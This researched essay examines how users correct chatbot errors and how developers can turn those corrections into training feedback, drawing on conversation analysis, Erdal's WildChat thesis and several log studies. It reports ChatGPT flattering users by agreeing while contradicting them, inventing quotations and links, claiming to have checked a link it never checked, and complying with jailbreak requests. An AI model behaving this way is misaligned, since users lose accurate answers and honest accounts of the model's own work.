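# How users correct AI errors, and what their corrections are worth as feedback

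## What counts as a correction, and how it can reach a model

A chatbot is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary written language. When a chatbot makes a mistake, some users say so, some hint at it, and others rephrase the question or give up. These responses shape the rest of the conversation, and the companies that build language models can also collect them as feedback, meaning evidence of which replies were good and which were bad. The value of that evidence depends on how people correct chatbots, and they carry over habits from correcting one another.

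Suppose four people ask a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Sydney". One replies, "No, the capital is Canberra." A second asks, "Isn't it Canberra?" A third writes only "Wrong". The fourth closes the window and looks the answer up elsewhere.

In a direct correction, the user states flatly that the answer is wrong, as in "No, the capital is Canberra." "Wrong" is also direct, but it is a withheld answer, meaning a correction that rejects the reply without giving the right answer. In a softened correction, the user uses a question, a hedge or a suggestion, such as "Isn't it Canberra?" A correction is absent when the user closes the window, carries on, rephrases or starts again without saying that anything was wrong.

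The tone of these messages is separate from the information they carry. Tone is how bluntly the user makes the point. Information is how much anyone could learn from the message, which might be what is right, what is wrong, or only that something is wrong. The two messages that name Canberra carry the same information in different tones. "Wrong" is very blunt but carries far less information. It rules out Sydney if that was the whole answer, but after ten paragraphs of travel advice it would not show which paragraph the user meant.

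### How people correct each other

Linguists and sociologists who study recorded talk use the term "repair" for how speakers fix an error or misunderstanding in a conversation. The classic account is *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977), which is based on a large collection of taped everyday conversations. They chose "repair" over "correction" because speakers also stop to search for a name they can't remember, where there is no error to replace. They also noticed that speakers often leave plain errors unrepaired, so the absence of correction is not unique to conversations with chatbots.

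Their main finding is that people correct themselves far more often than others correct them, because of how turns are ordered in conversation. The speaker has the first chance to fix a mistake, in the middle of the sentence, and another in the short pause after it. Most repairs happen at one of these two points. Listeners rarely interrupt, and they often wait a moment after the turn ends, which gives the speaker more time to fix the mistake. In one recording, a boy playing tag counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten", and a girl who has plainly heard the mistake waits until he reaches ten to ask, "Eleven?"

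Even then, the listener usually only starts the repair, with a "Huh?", a "Who?" or a repeat of the doubtful word, and leaves the speaker to complete it. In one example, Ken mentions a "waiter", and his friend Al, who already has the right word in mind, just asks "Wait-er?" Ken changes it to "waitress", and Al remarks that this is better.

Listeners rarely correct a speaker outright, and when they do, they tend to soften the correction, as in "Quail, I think" or "You mean narrow?" Schegloff and colleagues explain that a listener who understands a remark well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to answer it, which is what listeners nearly always do. Because a correction takes the place of that answer, the other person is apt to take it as disagreement, so listeners soften it. Most of the blunt corrections on the tapes follow a guess that invited one, as when the man who said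 "Quail, I think" is told that it is a pigeon. In this research, "preference" is a technical term for the way turns and sequences are built, and the 1977 paper makes no claim about what the participants want.

It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. In conversation, a person who waits a moment may hear the speaker correct the mistake. A chatbot can revise itself partway through a reply, but once an ordinary chat reply is finished, it writes nothing more until the user does, so waiting doesn't help. Leaving the correction to the speaker also works best when the speaker has merely slipped. Ken, for example, knew that the person was a waitress. A chatbot that has named the wrong capital may not be able to produce the right one, and a user who writes "Wrong" leaves it to try with less help than Ken had, since Al pointed to the faulty word.

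An exception is that adults seem to correct children openly and fairly often. Schegloff and colleagues suggest that the same may hold for anyone not yet competent in some domain, whatever their age, though they base this only on passing observation and a limited amount of tape. If they are right, a user who regards the chatbot as a learner would have more licence to correct it bluntly than one who regards it as an expert.

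### Face, and why a correction threatens it

The study of repair describes where softening occurs. *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) is the best-known attempt to explain it by what people want from one another. Its theory is built around "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Some acts, including contradiction, threaten face by their nature. Telling people that they have the capital of Australia wrong implies that they spoke without knowing, which damages their positive face.

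A speaker can correct someone bluntly, in a friendly way, with a hedge or a question, or through a hint, or can say nothing. In Brown and Levinson's account, blunt wording suits situations where the matter is urgent, the parties are busy with a task, or the correction serves the hearer. Much chatbot use is task work, so the theory is compatible with both blunt and polite users, and we can't predict from it alone which a chatbot will encounter.

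Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, object to the theory more broadly. They argue that it covers the softening of face threats in general, which they do not equate with politeness, and that analysts should not decide in advance what counts as polite. This matters little for the study of corrections, which is concerned with the softening itself. Bar-Or, Regev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction*, raise a more difficult objection, that face may be too strong a concept for dealings with computers. If a program has no self-image to injure, users do not need to protect its face when they correct it.

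People may still hedge. One explanation is habit, and a line of experiments with computers is relevant to it. Another is that hedging protects the user, because someone who asks "Isn't it Canberra?" and is wrong loses less face than someone who stated it as fact. Some users also hedge because they are unsure. A researcher reading the conversation afterwards sees the same question mark in every case and cannot tell whether the user was certain but polite or was guessing. A developer would want to give those two kinds of correction very different weight.

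### Five kinds of feedback in chat logs

Researchers who search large collections of conversations need categories they can identify from the text. The most widely used scheme here comes from *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024). The scheme defines feedback as any part of a user's message that refers to the model's last reply, and divides it into four negative types and one positive type. All the examples below come from that paper, except the one for rephrasing.

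| Type | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks for the same thing again, as if the conversation were just beginning | "Which city is the seat of Australia's government?" |
| Make aware with correction | Points out the error and adds what is wrong or how to fix it | "No, I wanted…" |
| Make aware without correction | Points out the error and adds nothing | "That's incorrect" |
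| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the reply should have contained | "Was it like that?" |
| Positive feedback | Confirms that the reply was good, or gives thanks | "Thank you!" |

These types divide messages mainly by the information they contain. A user who writes "That's incorrect" rejects the answer without supplying the right one. There is no category for tone, so a softly worded correction is hard to classify. Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital and the user replies, "Isn't it Canberra?" One annotator could label the reply a correction because it supplies the right answer, while another could label it a request for clarification because it asks for confirmation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues place requests for clarification between praise and complaint, on the ground that the model's answer was heading in the right direction, which "Sydney" was not. A polite user's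 correction could therefore be recorded as a milder complaint than it was.

A user who responds to an error by closing the window leaves no feedback in the data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took their types of negative feedback from an earlier scheme, which also had a category for users who ignore an error and continue. They dropped that category because silence can be read as ignoring an error only if someone has already marked the reply as wrong, and nobody had done so for their conversations. Their estimate that about 30% of chats contain feedback therefore includes only users who left some trace, and doesn't measure how many errors users let pass.

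Papers differ on whether a remark such as "that's wrong" is explicit or implicit feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call it explicit, because the user states the judgement outright. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, adopt the same five types of feedback but call them implicit, because no one asked the user for a verdict. Under the second usage, which is more convenient, explicit feedback is a judgement given through a channel made for it, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and implicit feedback is a judgement that someone infers from what the user writes or does next.

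### From a message to a changed model

Most corrections affect only the conversation in which they are made. A language model generates each reply from the text of the conversation so far, so once a user has typed "No, the capital of Australia is Canberra", the next reply can take account of it. The correction doesn't change the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, so the next person to ask may still get the answer Sydney. Some products also have a memory feature that carries details into the same user's later chats, but this doesn't change the parameters either. For a correction to change the model, the developer has to collect it and train on it, which can be done in several ways.

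The shortest route from a user's correction to a model starts with a feedback button. A thumbs-down marks a particular reply as bad and is clearly a complaint, but it carries no more information than typing "Wrong" would.

A follow-up message can carry much more, but someone has to find it among many messages that are not feedback. Developers can use a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to do this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues described their five types to Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, and had it mark the passages that contained feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations. It marked 173,859 passages. In a sample where a human annotator had found 101 pieces of feedback, Mixtral marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and it gave only 38 of those the right type. It never used the label for an error pointed out without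 a correction. Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt for GPT-4o-mini and had it label every user turn after the first. It chose correctly among six labels, the five types plus "no feedback", about half the time. Both models are old and a current one would probably do better, but any labeling mistakes will carry over into any training that uses the labels.

Once the feedback is labeled, the simplest method is to train the model to imitate the replies that users praised. Another method uses preference pairs, which are two replies to the same request with one marked as better. When a user rephrases a request, the replies to the two versions can form such a pair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues propose treating the later reply as the better one, which they acknowledge is an assumption.

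Developers can use preference pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a request and a reply and returns a score. They adjust it until it tends to give the preferred reply in each pair the higher score, then use its scores to guide the chatbot's training. A user's correction affects the chatbot indirectly here, by helping to shape a scoring rule that also applies to replies on subjects the user never mentioned.

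A reward-model comparison by Liu and colleagues tests the assumption that later replies are better. They took conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which the user had given negative feedback and compared the replies before and after it. The reward model scored the later reply higher in 58% of cases when it was given the user's feedback, and in 25% when it was not. The comparison covers every kind of negative feedback, not just rephrasing, and the later reply answered a different message, which must account for some of the gap. Even so, 58% is a weak basis for labelling every second attempt an improvement.

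The route that makes most use of a correction's information is to rewrite the failed reply. Call the user's request *u*₁, the model's reply *m*₁ and the user's feedback *u*₂. Liu and colleagues gave all three to a stronger language model, φ, and had it produce a new reply to the original request:

*m*\* = φ(*u*₁, *m*₁, *u*₂)

The developer then trains the chatbot to answer *u*₁ with *m*\* at the first attempt. As a control, Liu and colleagues also had the stronger model answer the request without seeing what followed, φ(*u*₁), because a stronger model would improve many replies without any help from the user. Comparing the two shows what the feedback contributes. The researchers also separate the polarity of feedback (good or bad) from its content, and only content gives the rewriting model something new to work with. If the user writes "Isn't it Canberra?", the model gets the name of the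 city, but if the user just rejects the answer with "Wrong", the model has to find the capital itself.

### What developers may collect

All of these routes require a conversation that the developer may train on, and the main companies have somewhat different rules about which conversations qualify. In August 2026, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allowed training on individual ChatGPT users' chats unless they opted out. Sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Business accounts and the API, through which other companies build on OpenAI's models, are excluded from training by default.

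According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, the company may use consumer chats to improve its Claude models if the user has agreed. It may also use chats flagged for safety review, mainly to improve how it enforces its rules. When users allow training, Anthropic keeps the data for five years under its *Summary of changes to our Privacy Policy* (2025). By default, it does not train on commercial customers' chats.

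When Gemini's Keep Activity setting is on, Google may train its models on users' chats, and human reviewers may see them. Turning it off keeps new chats out of training. These rules come from Google's privacy notice, as reproduced in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Turning the setting off does not end all human review, because Google (2026) still allows reviewers to help protect the company, its users and the public.

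All three companies make an exception for feedback that users submit. OpenAI may train on an entire conversation after a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic reserves the right to train on material submitted through its thumbs buttons, including by commercial customers, and Google excludes feedback from the protection that Keep Activity gives. When a ChatGPT user who has opted out types "No, the capital is Canberra", the correction affects only that conversation. If the user then clicks thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole exchange, including the typed correction.

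## Recorded conversations with ChatGPT: a softened, a direct and a withheld correction

Erdal's master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (2025), examines conversations in which six users tried to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes. Like the 1977 study of repair, it uses conversation analysis, in which the analyst goes through a transcript turn by turn and works out how each turn responds to the one before. One user softened the correction, another made three direct corrections in a row, and a third kept rejecting answers without giving the right one.

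Five of the users were writing to GPT-3.5-turbo and one to GPT-4. Erdal dates the chats to April–June 2023, but the thesis identifies two of them inconsistently, so their exact dates are uncertain. Both models are obsolete, and current chatbots can search the web and are less likely to invent a link, so the mistakes are dated. The ways users responded are probably less dated, though people who have since learned what chatbots get wrong may correct them differently.

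### How Erdal found the conversations

The chats come from WildChat, a public collection that the Allen Institute for AI gathered between April 2023 and April 2024. The institute offered free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a website for machine-learning developers, and recorded the conversations with the users' consent. These users may know more about language models than most people.

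Erdal began with 990,372 conversations and kept those in English that had at least six messages, no code blocks and few messages that a classifier had flagged as toxic. That left 97,729. The length requirement alone removed almost three-quarters of the collection, including every conversation in which the user saw an error in the first or second reply and left. Erdal also required that the user object to one reply and still treat the matter as unresolved after the next, so the thesis is mostly about corrections that failed or led to further argument.

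The first search returned 13,055 user messages that began with a word such as "no", "but" or "actually", or had a word such as "wrong" or "incorrect" in the first sentence. Erdal looked through several hundred of them and found four suitable conversations, then came across a fifth while browsing. In these five, ChatGPT tended to open its replies to complaints with an apology, so the second search looked for two apologetic replies in a row. It returned 1,937 stretches of conversation. Erdal read 161 of them and found 19 more suitable conversations. If those 161 were typical, the unread stretches would contain roughly 200 others.

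Erdal says she or he chose six of the 24 for close analysis because they looked interesting, so they can show what some users do but not how common it is. The searches also favoured certain users. The first would find blunt corrections more easily than polite ones, since its list included "are you sure" but not "isn't it". The second did not depend on the user's wording, but it required two apologies from ChatGPT, which was unlikely to apologise to someone who had not complained. A user who noticed an error but didn't mention it could therefore appear in the thesis only if they had objected to something else.

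### A question that contains the answer

One user asked GPT-4 to describe the asteroid Perdix. The reply was nearly 300 words long and began by giving the catalogue number as 11195. The user wrote, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" GPT-4 apologised, agreed that the number was 8758 and thanked the user for the correction.

The message is softly worded but about as informative as a correction can be, because the user picks out one detail from a long reply, says it is wrong and supplies the replacement.

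Erdal allows that the user may have been either courteous or unsure, and the rest of the chat doesn't settle which. The user went on to ask "why did you say 11195?" and later requested an overview of "Perdix (8758)", which sounds certain, but by then GPT-4 had agreed. Its agreement was weak evidence that the user was right, because ChatGPT reversed itself twice on whether a number was prime when Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, only asked if it was sure.

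The hedge in another of Erdal's conversations is much easier to interpret. A user wanted the driver support page for an Acer laptop, clicked the link GPT-3.5 provided and got an error page. The user quoted the error, "The page you are looking for cannot be found", and added, "I think that link is wrong". The user could see that the link had failed, so Erdal takes "I think" as softening the complaint. A developer who treated every hedged correction as a guess would discard this reliable one.

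The quoted error makes the laptop case clear, but most softened corrections include no such evidence. The developer doesn't need to know how sure the user was about a fact like a catalogue number, though, because anyone can look it up. The user's confidence matters more when there is nothing to look up, as when someone writes, "Didn't I ask for a shorter version?"

The asteroid chat continued well after the number was right. The user asked why GPT-4 had said 11195 and added, "did you hallucinate?", using the common term for a chatbot's confident inventions. GPT-4 replied that this was an error in the information, not a hallucination. The user answered, still hedging, "i think you may have hallucinated". GPT-4 then claimed that an AI could not hallucinate, the user objected that the phenomenon was widely known, and they argued until the user gave up and returned to the asteroid. None of these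 messages adds anything about Perdix. The log therefore contains several complaints, all stemming from one wrong number that the user had corrected at the first attempt.

Erdal's first search would have missed the correction because it contains none of the words on the list. Erdal found it through the apologies.

### Three flat corrections

Nancy B. was a patient in Quebec who won the legal right to refuse the treatment keeping her alive. When a user asked GPT-3.5 for a paragraph on her case, *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, it instead described a 17-year-old with cancer whose Jehovah's Witness parents refused to let her have blood transfusions.

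The user replied that this was incorrect and that the case was about "the right to withdraw medical care". GPT-3.5 apologised, told the user "You are correct", and described a woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband wanted her feeding tube removed while her parents wanted her kept alive. The user had supplied only the subject of the case, and GPT-3.5 had made up new facts to fit it.

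The second correction addressed the central point: "no she chose to withdraw care herself". GPT-3.5 thanked the user, apologised and again wrote "You are correct", but in the same sentence it said that Nancy B. was in a coma and "unable to make her own medical decisions". This contradicted the correction, because a woman in a coma can't choose to withdraw care. A program that judged success by looking for an apology or agreement would have missed the failure.

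On the third attempt the user wrote "no that is not correct" and added about 175 words of facts about the case, which Erdal traced to a law-journal article. According to this text, Nancy B. was lucid and wanted to come off her respirator, her family had come to accept this, and the judge had visited her in hospital and found her wish genuine. GPT-3.5 apologised a third time and paraphrased what the user had pasted.

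All three corrections were flat in tone, but they differed in how much information they contained. The third worked, but by then the user had supplied nearly everything the paragraph needed. One conversation can't show how many of the 175 words were necessary. Perhaps a sentence saying that Nancy B. was conscious and on a respirator would have been enough.

The second correction failed because GPT-3.5 did not use it properly. The message itself was short, true and specific, and a person would have understood from it that the patient was conscious. It could still be worth collecting as feedback if a developer later gave the conversation to a stronger model and asked for a better first answer, as Liu and colleagues did.

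The user's response to the next error is harder to spot in a log. Asked for a paragraph on the moral complexity of the case, GPT-3.5 wrote that Nancy B.'s parents "disagreed with her decision", which contradicted the text the user had just pasted. This time the user did not object. In the next message, the user told GPT-3.5 to "exclude any mention about family involvement", and it complied without apologising.

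Erdal reads that instruction as a repair, which the earlier corrections make plausible. On its own, it looks like an ordinary request for an edit, and the user may have had other reasons for wanting the family left out. It counts here as an absent correction because the user never says that anything was wrong. It solved the user's problem by removing everything about the family, both true and false. A developer training on it would learn that this user wanted less about the family, but not whether the parents had disagreed.

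The user then wrote "thanks", and more than eleven hours later returned to the same chat for help with more paragraphs on the case and on assisted dying. WildChat's interface did not save conversations, so the user must have kept the browser tab open. Erdal suggests the user kept it because the chat finally contained the correct facts. That makes sense, since a new chat would have started without the corrections.

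### "thats wrong"

In a third conversation, a user pasted some lines of a hymn without asking a question. GPT-3.5 identified them as "Hail the Day that Sees Him Rise" by Charles Wesley. The user replied, "thats not the right song", and GPT-3.5 apologised and offered "Zion's Walls". The user wrote, "thats wrong", and GPT-3.5 apologised again and offered "Come, Thou Fount of Every Blessing". The user gave the title only after this third wrong answer, writing "THE HYMN IS BABYLON IS FALLEN".

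The user almost certainly knew the answer all along. Only 11 seconds passed between the end of GPT-3.5's third guess and the end of its reply to the message in capitals. In that time the user read the guess and typed the message, and GPT-3.5 wrote its reply, which left little time to look anything up.

*Managing counterinformings* (Robinson, 2009) examines talk between people, where speakers also hold back answers they know. A counterinforming is a response in which a speaker takes a position that conflicts with what someone else has said, and claims to be the one who knows. Normally the speaker includes something, such as an explanation, that helps the other person reconcile the two positions. Leaving it out can be a way to control the exchange, because the other person then has to work out the answer alone or ask for it, and asking means admitting that the first speaker knows better.

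Erdal applies this to the hymn and sees a user holding the chatbot responsible for not knowing better. The transcript fits that reading, particularly once the user starts typing in capitals. It also fits a more ordinary one, in which the user types "thats wrong" because it is quick and expects a machine to keep trying until it gets the answer right. Robinson's speakers were dealing with people, who might feel pressure when someone withholds an answer. The chat doesn't show whether this user thought GPT-3.5 would feel it too.

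GPT-3.5 conceded the error and, in the same reply, asserted another title as firmly as the one before, where a person would normally have asked for the right one. It did the same with the hymn's lyrics. The user asked for them, rejected the first set with "wrong lyrics, right tune" and rejected the second with "wrong". That was the user's fourth message rejecting an answer without replacing it, and only then did GPT-3.5 ask for the correct version. The user pasted three verses straight away. How much a developer can learn when a user withholds the correct answer therefore depends partly on whether the chatbot asks for it, because a simple question may be enough to get it.

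GPT-3.5 accepted the corrections that did not identify the hymn. When the user finally named the hymn, "Babylon is Fallen", in capitals, the model replied that the lines did not come from it. After another message in capitals, it conceded a different point, about where the song came from. Whether the model accepted a correction was therefore a poor guide to whether the user was right. The message naming the hymn was the most useful in the exchange, because the two calmer rejections had each ruled out only one hymn among thousands.

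After GPT-3.5 gave two more broken links, the laptop user wrote "wrong again" but supplied no replacement, because they didn't know the right link and had asked ChatGPT to find it. The hymn user, who wrote "thats wrong", did know the answer, but a developer could not tell that from the words alone. It was worth asking the hymn user for the answer, while only a working link would have helped the laptop user.

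### Users who leave without a correction

The person asking about Nancy B. had already tried once in an earlier chat, where GPT-3.5 said the case concerned a woman sterilised without her consent. The user only retyped the name of the case, got the same story, and left. Twenty-nine seconds later, a new chat began from the same internet address with the same request, and the user made the three flat corrections in that chat.

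Erdal infers from those corrections that the user had recognised the first story as false and restarted the chat to get rid of it. Restarting was sensible, because the earlier conversation had begun with an unrelated email that could still affect the replies. The first chat alone shows only a request, a repeated case name and the user's departure, which could equally come from someone who was content with the paragraph. Erdal could connect the two chats because WildChat records a scrambled form of each user's internet address. A researcher who treated every conversation as separate would miss this evidence of an error.

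Another user left the conversation after what Erdal considers a test. The user had asked for ancient Greek texts that mention laurels for Olympic athletes. GPT-3.5 listed ten, including a passage in Pausanias's *Description of Greece* that it quoted as saying victors wore crowns of wild olive. The link to the passage worked, but the page describes the sculptures on a temple and doesn't contain the quotation.

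The user wrote "i cannot find the line you mentioned", which reported only a failure to find the line and left GPT-3.5 to infer the error. GPT-3.5 apologised for the link, although there was nothing wrong with it, then supplied it again and repeated the invented quotation at greater length. The user then asked for the full text of the section. Erdal interprets this as a check on whether GPT-3.5 could produce the real text, since the user had already visited the page. GPT-3.5 returned an even longer invented version, and the user wrote nothing more.

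This reading is likely but not certain. The user may have wanted the whole passage to make sure that the line wasn't elsewhere in it. Either way, the conversation ends with the user making a request and ChatGPT appearing to fulfil it, and nothing in that exchange shows that the answer is false. A developer would have to open the page and compare the texts, as Erdal did, to find that out. The complaint came earlier and concerned one quotation, although by the end the user had reason to distrust the other nine items on the list too.

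People also let each other's errors pass. *Abdicated Other Correction* (2006) describes listeners who could have spotted a mistake but accepted the statement with a small sign of acknowledgement. The speaker then corrected the mistake unprompted, and the listener responded to the corrected version in the same way as to the wrong one. In those cases the speaker's own correction exposed the error that the listener had let pass, but GPT-3.5 made no such correction for the two users who left.

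### A robot called "mister"

The title of Erdal's thesis comes from the laptop chat. After the third broken link, the user complained about now having to look for the page alone and added, "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister." The message treats ChatGPT both as a tool, by calling it a robot the user has, and as a person, by addressing it as "mister".

Erdal coins the word "socioinstrument" for a chatbot that users treat both as a tool they know to be unreliable and as something that owes them an explanation. Earlier research on a toy robot found that people switched between these attitudes during an encounter, greeting the robot at one moment and picking it up like an object the next. The Nancy B. user fits that pattern, first discarding a chat without a word, then correcting GPT-3.5 three times with no courtesies, and finally thanking it. Erdal claims, however, that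 some users hold both attitudes at once. The asteroid user shows this better than the laptop user, because they asked GPT-4 to explain itself and hedged when they disputed the explanation, while knowing that such systems hallucinate.

The evidence for this is thin. "Mister" may be a joke, or the choice of someone writing in a second language, and a hedge may just be habit. Erdal could not ask the users what they meant. But the transcripts show that people who know they are dealing with a machine may still complain to it as they would to a person. They also show that such complaints can be useless as corrections, since the laptop user's longest and most heartfelt message contains nothing that would help anyone find the page.

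ChatGPT's replies encourage this. GPT-3.5 told the laptop user that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked any link. Erdal calls this "performative accountability", meaning text that has the form of an explanation but no memory of a reason behind it. When users questioned the replies of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, its stock phrases soon stopped making sense. A language model can produce an apology and a plausible excuse each time, so the user has less reason to stop asking.

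In the last of the six conversations, an excuse of this kind changed what the user was complaining about. The user wanted to get round the restrictions on an iPad and had opened with a long prompt that told GPT-3.5, among other things, to make up answers it didn't know. GPT-3.5 supplied download links that didn't work. The user first wrote "It didn't work" and then asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" GPT-3.5 said it had misled the user, who replied "Dick move dude" and left. The first report described the error better than the final complaint, which was about dishonesty and relied on a statement that the user's own question had prompted.

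## How often users correct chatbots in large conversation logs

Since 2024, several groups have tried to search large collections of chats and count corrections like those in Erdal's conversations. Their headline figures range from about 30% of conversations to more than 80% of messages, largely because the groups count different things.

### Most feedback does not say that anything is wrong

Don-Yehiya and colleagues began by counting feedback by hand in LMSYS-Chat-1M. One of them took the first 300 conversations, dropped those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. Users rephrased what they had said 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, pointed out an error and corrected it 18 times, pointed one out without correcting it 13 times, and gave praise nine times.

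Users told the model outright that something was wrong in only 31 of the 101 pieces of feedback. These came from at most 14% of the 223 conversations, less than half the paper's figure of about 30% for feedback in general. Some of the requests for clarification may also have been softened corrections.

A second annotator also annotated the first 100 conversations. The two agreed fairly well on where there was feedback, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Where both saw feedback, they chose the same type 79% of the time.

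The researchers ran Mixtral over the whole collection, and it marked feedback in 115,312 conversations, about a third of those in which the user wrote more than once. That is less than 12% of the full million, because most chats ended after a single reply.

These totals are rough because Mixtral was often wrong in the hand-labelled sample, though some of its mistakes were debatable. In one, a user asked a chatbot how it worked, got a general description, and then wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this as a request for something missing from the answer, while the researchers considered it a new question.

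Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked at a sample of 100 conversations with an older chatbot from 2019. Annotators had marked 48 errors in them, but users had given only 11 pieces of feedback. The newer conversations contained more than twice as much feedback. The researchers suggest that people give more feedback to better models because they expect more of them and talk to them more naturally. The reason is uncertain because the two collections also differ in other ways. Still, a log with little feedback can contain many errors, as the older collection did.

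### Labelling every message

To see how feedback develops over a conversation, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations (75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat). They later dropped one LMSYS conversation because its labels were faulty. The table gives the share of messages at each point in the conversation that contained feedback of any kind.

| User's message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
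|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Together, these make up 271 of 327 messages, or 83%. Their classifier test results on the fully labelled conversations imply a lower share, about two-thirds, and the paper does not explain the difference. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on which of the six labels it should have.

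Neither column represents ordinary chats. The LMSYS column includes only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The paper describes the WildChat conversations as a random sample, but 30 of the 34 reached a third user message. Only about a quarter of all WildChat conversations get that far, judging by how many Erdal's length requirement removed, so the sample must have favoured long chats. Long chats probably contain more feedback, because a user who gets a good answer straight away has less reason to continue.

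A high feedback rate also does not mean a high error rate. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because the first plot did not fully satisfy the user. Yet the plot may have been accurate, and the user may not have mentioned labels before. They also count "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step" as both praise and negative feedback, although the user seems to have liked the answer and wanted the rest of it.

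The categories also do not separate false statements from misunderstood requests or changes of mind. In both "No, the capital is Canberra" and "No, I wanted a shorter version", the user points out a problem and explains how to fix it, so the two get the same label. Counting only factual corrections would require checking the chatbot's replies for errors, which neither group did.

Praise was also rare in these conversations, and it is a poor guide to which replies were good. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 requests that led to praise with 1,000 random ones from each collection, and found that those that led to praise were slightly more toxic. They read some of these requests and found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were "jailbreaking", or trying to get the model to break its own rules. Refusals explain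 few of the complaints, since they made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere.

Hand labelling is slow, so larger counts depend on a classifier. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which found only 35.9% of the messages with feedback in the fully labelled conversations. Of the messages it flagged, 61.1% contained feedback. It found 69.2% of the feedback in an easier set of short excerpts, each consisting of a request, a reply and a message known to be feedback. The full conversations are closer to what developers face when they try to learn from real conversations, because they don't know in advance where the feedback is.

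The two classifiers also erred in opposite directions. For every 100 pieces of feedback that the human annotators found, GPT-4o-mini flagged about 59 messages and Mixtral marked about 133 passages. Automatic counts can therefore be far too low or far too high, and developers need a hand-labelled sample to tell which.

### Friction in 250,000 Claude chats

The chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are mostly with models that are now obsolete. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University studied a much more recent random sample of 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai, from 25 April to 9 May 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers never saw the chats. They wrote questions, Anthropic had a language model answer them for each conversation, and the researchers received totals for groups of similar conversations.

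They found friction, defined as anything that slows the user's progress towards a goal, in 49.7% of conversations. Friction includes wrong answers and misunderstandings, but also vague requests and rounds of clarification.

The labelling model attributed 19.4% of these cases to the user, nearly always because the request left something out, and 38.6% to Claude. In the other 42.0% both contributed, typically when Claude misread a vague request. Hallucination was the main source in 8.3% of cases, or about 4% of all conversations. This is the closest figure in these logs to a rate of factual errors, but it is not a good one, because it leaves out false statements that both the user and the labelling model missed, and the mixed cases may include others.

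Users responded with what Shao and colleagues call repair in 49.7% of the conversations with friction, coincidentally the same percentage as the share of all conversations that had friction. Repair therefore occurred in about a quarter of all conversations. The term covers more than correction, since it also includes pasting in a document that Claude couldn't open. In another 22.3% of the conversations with friction, users reformulated the request.

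When users corrected a factual error, the friction in the conversation was labelled "productive", meaning that it led to progress, 76.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for repairs in general. The corrections may not explain the difference, because users may correct only the errors that look easy to fix. The labelling model also inferred progress from the transcript, so it would probably have labelled GPT-4's immediate agreement about the asteroid's number as productive even if the user had been wrong.

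The researchers did little testing of the labels. For each question, they compared the model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until all the answers matched. Because they revised and tested the instructions on the same ten conversations, the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the model labeled 250,000 new ones.

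The study also misses users who start again in a new chat, as the person asking about Nancy B. did. The researchers counted restarts only within the same conversation, where they made up 0.8% of responses to friction, and acknowledge that the true figure could be higher.

### Coding agents: objections, interruptions and deleted code

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete programming tasks. Its users may object more often than users of ordinary chatbots, because they can run the code and see it fail. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from developers who chose to record their work with such agents and publish the logs. By September 2026, the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 software projects, with over 229,000 user messages. About 69% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

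In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Pushback could be a correction ("actually the API uses POST not GET"), a rejection ("undo that"), or a report that the code didn't work.

This definition is narrower than Liu and colleagues' definition. Baumann and colleagues treat "change the button color to blue" as a normal next step, although it is much like asking for a label on a plot. A fairer comparison is with the 31 messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M in which users said outright that something was wrong. Those conversations had about 150 follow-up messages, so users complained in roughly one in five, and including conversations with no feedback would lower that share. On this rough estimate, people object to coding agents at least twice as often as they objected to early chatbots.

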